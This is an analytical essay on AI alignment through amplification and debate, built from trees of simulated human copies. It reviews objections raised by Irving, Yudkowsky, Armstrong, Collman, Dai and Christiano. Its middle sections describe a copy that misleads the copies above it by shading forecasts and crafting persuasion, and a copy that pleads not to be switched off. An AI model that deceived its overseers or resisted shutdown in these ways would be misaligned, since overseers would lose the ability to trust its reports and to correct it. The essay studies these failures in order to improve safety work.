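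Irving's proposal assumes only that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In his debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues against her. Bob may replace the person's answers to any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, with whatever he likes. If Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under every replacement Bob could make. An argument that depends on one judgement about housing would fail if Bob could replace that judgement, but one that reached the same conclusion separately from rents, building permits and old maps might survive.

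A list of all the questions Bob rejects would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The system resets Cliff every time and uses random questions to check that he isn't rejecting too many. Irving notes that Cliff might need to work out a great deal in advance.

He also points out that "a fraction of questions" could mean two different things. A person may be wrong about one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask. But trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that all fall within that one in 1,000, and then the person could be wrong nearly every time. A large tree has a similar problem even if nobody is steering it, because it contains many questions that no person has ever been asked.

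A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could check a sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, but this sets ε by usefulness rather than safety. The reader also worried that any one subject makes up a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If transit accounts for less than ε of them, Bob could replace every answer about transit, and Alice could never prove anything about transit. The proposal is a theoretical sketch, and it needs a good answer to this objection before it could help with a real transit plan.

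In a comment, Irving describes amplification and debate as shortcuts for evaluating a huge computation that systematic human bias can spoil before training begins. HCH is such a computation, and a perfectly faithful simulation of the human would reproduce the bias throughout it.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Hugh can also go wrong by combining sound answers as if they were independent. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for plans to have AI agents do alignment research. In such a plan, each generation of agents studies whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals, and someone combines the results into an overall probability. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

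They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe. To use invented figures, suppose each paper has a 10 per cent chance of missing a real danger. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and would all miss the danger if that theory were wrong. If the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the danger is at least 5 per cent. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is accurate, it is a mistake to multiply the ten chances of error as if they were independent.

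Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to agents that share training and internal weights, to reviewers with the same biases, and to research methods that everyone uses. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the links, because results can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a shared mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. With a powerful AI, a shared mistake might not be exposed until the AI is deployed.

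They give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes, and these don't all apply equally to copies of Hugh. Training for human approval can leave behind the errors that reviewers miss, and agents may make mistakes no human would think to look for. A faithful copy hasn't been through that training and makes human mistakes. But the copies have even more in common than the agents do, because Hugh writes each reply, reviews it and combines it with the others. If he takes an assumption for granted, ten replies may depend on it without mentioning it.

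Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting the work doesn't solve this, because existing methods can't satisfactorily recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Hugh could ask a copy to list the assumptions his ten replies share, which would catch those that a copy can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can predict sets of related events, and condensing a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. Their paper is an argument and does not measure how common these failures are.

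### How many pieces each kind of mistake allows

If every piece has to be right, the number of pieces at which a task becomes as likely to fail as to succeed is about 0.7 divided by the error rate per piece. The random errors in this table are independent, and someone counts the votes correctly:

| Error rate for one copy | Copies voting on each piece | Pieces at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, random | 1 | 69 |
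| 1 in 100, random | 3 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 100, random | 5 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 100, random | 7 | 2 million |
| 1 in 1,000, shared | any number | 690 |
| 1 in a million, shared | any number | 690,000 |

A Hugh who makes random mistakes on 1 per cent of questions and shared ones on 0.1 per cent will probably manage a task with a few dozen pieces. Between about 70 and 700 pieces, random mistakes are the main obstacle, and a vote among a few copies removes most of them. Beyond about 700, shared mistakes make failure more likely than success, and only better questions or a better-informed Hugh can help.

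Cousin_it's tree has 1,111,111,111 copies. If every copy's answer had to be right, taking 13 votes on each question would keep the risk of failure from random mistakes to about 2 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance of avoiding shared mistakes, Hugh could make them on at most about one question in 1.6 billion. Showing that he was that reliable would take billions of test questions with known answers.

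Real tasks don't need every answer to be right, so they can tolerate more mistakes than this. But nobody has measured the shared-error rate for judgements like the one about housing, and it may be much higher than for moving disks. If it is one in 100, then 69 essential judgements make failure as likely as success. A tree with three levels and ten questions per copy already has 111 copies.

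## How a copy's situation changes what it does

The mistakes counted so far all happen while Hugh is trying to help, but his willingness may depend on his situation. In the tree, he gets a question from someone he will never meet, works on it for a day and stops. He remembers nothing of the other copies and rarely learns what his answer was for.

People trust Hugh because of how he behaves among friends and colleagues, where he can see the results of his actions and has to live with them. Yudkowsky says an imitation would have to preserve the property of "still being a good person under some odd strains", such as being assembled into a huge tree. An exact copy has that property only if Hugh has it, and nobody has watched him in a copy's circumstances.

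### Good people in a Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Searle used the example to argue that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. He is interested in the consequence for the person, who can't make the system order a meal they like because they don't know which symbols mean what.

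Yudkowsky, who called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", argues that a person's goodness applies only to things the person understands. Hugh would refuse to help design a poison if he knew that it was one, but a copy asked only to multiply two numbers from the design would do so with a clear conscience. When nobody in the tree understands the procedure they are carrying out, their good intentions can't affect what it does.

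The commenter who was sceptical about scientists with ten minutes each also considered what decent copies would do if they could solve a problem only by acting as parts of a program that none of them understood. If the copies realised that they couldn't make it safe, they would decline to run it, and the tree would fail at the task without doing harm. Otherwise they would run it. Much therefore depends on the few copies near the top, who decide whether to set up the program.

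Christiano answered that other copies could inspect the program. If it is working against them, it must contain reasoning about how to do so, and copies could look for that reasoning if they can split up the job of understanding it. He expected this to be easier than the original task. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky if the splitting works, because the inspectors would understand enough for their goodness to matter. But it covers only harm that something in the program has planned. A transit plan might evict thousands of people because nobody asked where they would go, and an inspector looking for hostile reasoning would find none.

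### The prisoner and the pigeon

Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that a copy often can't tell whether its part of a task is harmful, because that depends on context it isn't given. Seizing someone and taking them away is usually wrong, but it may be right if the person is an escaped prisoner. Killing a pigeon matters little in a city with too many of them, but a great deal if the bird is the last male of its species. Even a copy with a harmless job, such as getting a good person to an important meeting, has to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way.

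Armstrong sees two ways to supply the context and dislikes both. The designers could tell every copy everything, but then the work would no longer be usefully divided. Or they could write instructions that cover every trade-off a copy might meet, but he thinks that for any complicated task, this is as hard as building a fully friendly AI.

A third option is for the copy to give a conditional answer. If Hugh has to list the cheapest buildings to demolish for a new line, he can write, "These five, but check whether anyone lives there." The copy above may know, or can ask. A decent person would probably add a warning like this whenever something about the piece looked wrong. This is harder with pieces that look innocent, like the multiplication. If Hugh attached a warning to every piece that might conceivably cause harm, the copies above would stop reading the warnings.

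Another thought experiment suggests that a helper with little context might still avoid the worst outcomes. The commenter had argued with Christiano about whether humans who did their best to be cooperative and cautious could help some aliens with a project that would decide the aliens' future. Christiano thought they could, with reasonable training. The commenter had doubted it, because humans would need to know a vast number of details about alien life, but later found it more plausible. There are few ways to destroy a civilisation, and outsiders could recognise most of them about as well as the aliens could. Smaller mistakes would probably be harmless, although the commenter still worried that the humans might accidentally manipulate many of the aliens.

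By this reasoning, Hugh might misjudge the pigeon but would still refuse to help with a massacre. However, the humans in the example can see what the aliens are trying to do, whereas a copy given one small piece of a dangerous plan may not know the plan exists.

### A copy that distrusts the copies above it

Armstrong also describes a well-meaning copy that sets out to deceive. He imagines himself at a middle level, with helpers who are capable but not too capable. He is satisfied that he can handle his own conflicting values there, but he doesn't trust whoever is at the higher levels, where the powers are greater, and he doubts that they will appreciate the nuances of his task.

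So he asks his helpers to find phrases that will persuade those people, work out which jobs he should delay and which he should rush, and reconstruct the whole project from the details of his own task. He can test the persuasion on himself, which works very well if the person above him is a copy. The next model learns from all this to manipulate people in pursuit of a goal. Armstrong says the simulated human wouldn't have to be evil or selfish to do this. If he had enough doubts about the method, it might seem the moral thing to do.

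In a tree of exact copies, the Hugh above has the same character as the Hugh below, which should remove much of the distrust, but the two have different information. In one of Armstrong's cases, a person's views have changed a great deal, and that person suspects the next person's views won't. This could happen in the tree every day, because all the copies start with the same opinions. A copy that spends its day reading about evictions near new transit lines may be firmly against the plan by evening, while the copy above, which asked only for a passenger forecast, still thinks what Hugh thought that morning.

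An honest Hugh would send the forecast with a sentence about the evictions. But he might doubt that one sentence could do what a day of reading did to him, and choose a figure from the low end of the plausible range instead. Suppose every copy that handles the forecast does the same, and each lowers it by 5 per cent. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, a figure that starts at the bottom passes through nine copies before it reaches the top, so the final forecast is

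0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

of the honest one. It is 37 per cent too low, although no copy changed it by more than the forecast's own uncertainty might excuse.

Hugh has a reason to be honest that an ordinary employee lacks. If he decides that shading a forecast is justified, every copy in his position decides the same thing, and no copy can rely on the reports it receives. A thoughtful Hugh might see this and report the honest figure. But he might also decide that the evictions make his case an exception, in which case every other copy that had read about them would make the same exception.

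The usual reply to Armstrong is that the copies should be corrigible, but this works only if Hugh himself is corrigible. The commenter who made this reply gave a religious fanatic as an example of someone who wouldn't be. Armstrong's case is harder because Hugh needn't be a fanatic. He may be willing to leave other people in control in ordinary life, but not when he believes that a stranger with enormous power is about to make a terrible mistake.

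Armstrong thinks designers could easily patch this failure. He is more worried that he thought of it quickly and expects to find others. In his view, patching holes until nobody can find more is a disastrous way to make something safe.

### The pressures Christiano wants to remove

Christiano's general reply to the Chinese room is that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select for something other than what people want. In his view, combining parts doesn't create misalignment by itself. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat.

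This answers a simple version of Yudkowsky's objection. A billion copies who add up a long column of figures don't understand what the total is for, but their ignorance alone doesn't make it harmful, because nothing in the tree selects for a harmful total. Christiano agreed, however, that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put the project "back to square one". Hugh could cause this himself by choosing, from many plans, the one that reads best.

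One reader accused Christiano of wilful blindness for saying he had removed the pressure, when even ordinary human employees often pursue their own interests. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal and that he had not claimed success. He also thought "even" was the wrong word, because human employees are a hard case. Their evolutionary history and their own thinking give them aims that differ from their employer's.

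That is a fair defence of a trained assistant, which need not have human motives. It is a weaker defence of a faithful simulation, because an exact copy of Hugh has his evolutionary history and his personal desires. The copies have no rival careers to pursue, but they may disagree with the user, and each may care what happens to it when its day ends.

In the same exchange, Christiano listed harmful pressures he was still struggling with. People may deliberately use powerful optimization to stay competitive but be unable to align it. Ideas that are good at spreading may outcompete useful ones as they pass from copy to copy. And a person may sometimes start planning towards a harmful goal, at random or because of the situation. Armstrong's well-meaning manipulator is an example of this last pressure. Christiano believed there were plausible ways to deal with all of them, but his reply to Armstrong's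 objection at this point only describes the problem.

### Why a copy would do what it is asked

Joe Collman raised a more general version of this worry with Christiano in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021. Everybody cares about some things more than the task they have been given. When the two conflict, one would expect a person to write whatever serves the things they care about, even if it has nothing to do with the question. For instance, a Hugh who is asked about transit but thinks malaria matters more might write an appeal for mosquito nets instead.

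Christiano mostly didn't consider this a major problem, partly because of how a company would train such a system in practice. The "human" would be a managed process in which contractors discuss difficult cases with each other and with the researchers. The contractors would answer the kinds of questions that matter in use, so the system wouldn't depend on guesses about how they would behave in strange circumstances. If the model's outputs started to include bribes or threats to the contractors, the researchers would find out, flag the model and coach the contractors.

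These precautions are sensible, but they don't help a copy in the idealised tree, which has no supervisor and perhaps nobody to talk to. Collman accepted that he had been thinking too much about an isolated human. He still thought that real questions might differ from those in training, because a question's contents can reveal how powerful the questioner is. He was more concerned about persuasion than threats. The more a questioner could do for the world, the more a well-meaning person would be tempted to give them useful advice they hadn't asked for.

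Christiano gave two other reasons that do apply to the tree. The first is that each person makes few moral decisions and doesn't have to be especially creative or wise, because the larger process handles most of the task. Collman objected that anyone who can reply in free text makes a moral decision every time, if only by choosing to answer the question. This seems right for a copy that can write a page, but a copy that must choose between three short messages has little room to moralize.

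The second reason is that most of the errors a person makes would not produce large-scale harmful planning. A copy that is bored may skim its reading, and one that is offended may refuse to answer, but such failures don't combine into a strategy. Christiano acknowledged that a person's systematic departures from what the researchers want could easily be worse than random errors, but he thought they would still be far from enough to stop the tree from being benign.

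This argument is convincing for carelessness and bad moods, but less so for a moral conviction, because copies that share one can push in the same direction without communicating. It also sets a low standard for the tree. In the transit forecast example, nobody plotted anything, but the city would still have made its decision using a figure 37 per cent too low. A tree can remain benign in Christiano's sense and still fail at a complex task because of its members' motives.

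Collman suggested that a model trained on people's answers might learn their hidden motives along with their behaviour. This could happen if some of the people in the process would rather send what they consider more useful, and give direct answers only to stay on the project. He wasn't sure he would still have this worry after examining it more closely.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

So far, Hugh's values have stayed the same and only his circumstances have changed. Wei Dai argued in two short 2018 posts that unfamiliar circumstances can make the values themselves unreliable. The posts won one of the $2,500 second prizes in a contest that Christiano funded (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement*).

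A machine learning system that recognises photographs very well can fail on images unlike those it learned from, and people can construct images that fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. He thinks that if people suddenly gained great power or found themselves in very strange situations, their values might give "essentially random answers". While working out what people like, even an AI that sincerely wanted to help might come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

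He had once thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it. That would be a problem for a large tree, where Hugh has to answer an enormous number of questions, many of them unlike anything he has met before.

One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. He asks whether the player may switch it off, and whether it matters if the player saves the game first without intending to resume it, or if identical creatures exist in other copies of the game. Most people have no settled answers. Hugh's copies would have a personal interest in the answers, because each copy is a simulated person who stops at the end of the day while other copies carry on.

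Vladimir Slepnev, one of the organisers of the prize, has pointed out that a simulated person might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and act differently. Dai added that a selfish simulated person might look after the simulation's interests instead of the original's. Even if Hugh would never cheat his employer, a copy of him might plead not to be switched off instead of writing a passenger forecast. Hugh's life outside the tree gives little indication of whether the copy would do this, because he has never had to consider it.

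Dai had described moral reflection as one of people's safety mechanisms, but cousin_it thought that reflection was the unsafe part and gut instinct the safeguard. Someone may reason that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, and be stopped by a feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, and that nobody's had prepared them for the creatures in the game. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other, so that a person feels confused when the two conflict. This fails when both are wrong in the same way, as in wishful thinking.

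Another AI safety researcher thought Dai overstated the comparison with machine learning. Image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one it evolved in. A person can also notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Dai agreed that people might eventually reach the right judgement if they had enough time and friendly people to talk to, but thought they would often be wrong until then.

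A copy has one day, so it may have to answer while it is still wrong. The tree has plenty of time, and other copies could continue the first one's thinking if it wrote down its doubts, but a feeling that something is wrong is often hard to put into words. In the discussion, the researcher mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who said that waterboarding was an acceptable method of interrogation, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant. If even a full description didn't change his mind, a short note from another copy may not change Hugh's.

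Dai suggested improving the simulated person's surroundings. He imagined people living with others in a familiar, supportive virtual environment and facing strange experiences only when they felt ready. Some of this would be easy to add to a tree, such as letting a copy wake up in its own study and talk to a friend at lunch. But questions would still arrive when the task required them, whether or not the copy was ready, and talking to the friend would use up some of its day.

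Christiano did not dispute that people behave badly on some inputs. He described his disagreement with Dai as a mild one over how important and how tractable the various problems are. He thought researchers would need to train the people whose answers the system learns from, and also find ways to use those people that tolerate their remaining faults, since researchers clearly couldn't remove most of the faults.

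### What nobody has tried on people

Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Dai and Christiano all use imagined cases to argue about how a copy would behave. None of them reports an experiment in which people take a copy's place and have a chance to behave badly. Ought's relays and its trial with film reviews tested whether people got the right answers, but not whether they would notice that they were helping with something harmful, or mislead a colleague for a good cause. Dai later said he would like to see empirical evidence of how serious these problems are.

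Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could divide a job with a harmful purpose into pieces of different sizes and record the size at which people start to object. They could also have one group spend a day reading about evictions and another group read about something else, then ask both to send a passenger forecast to someone who had not read about evictions. If the first group gave lower figures, the researchers could check whether adding space for a comment removed the difference.

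The rest of a copy's situation would be much harder to reproduce. A volunteer knows they will go home in the evening and remember what they did. They can imagine being one of a billion copies, but they may behave differently from someone who believes it. A simulated Hugh could believe it, and researchers could observe what he did, but they couldn't confirm that the real Hugh would have done the same, because they can't put him in that position.
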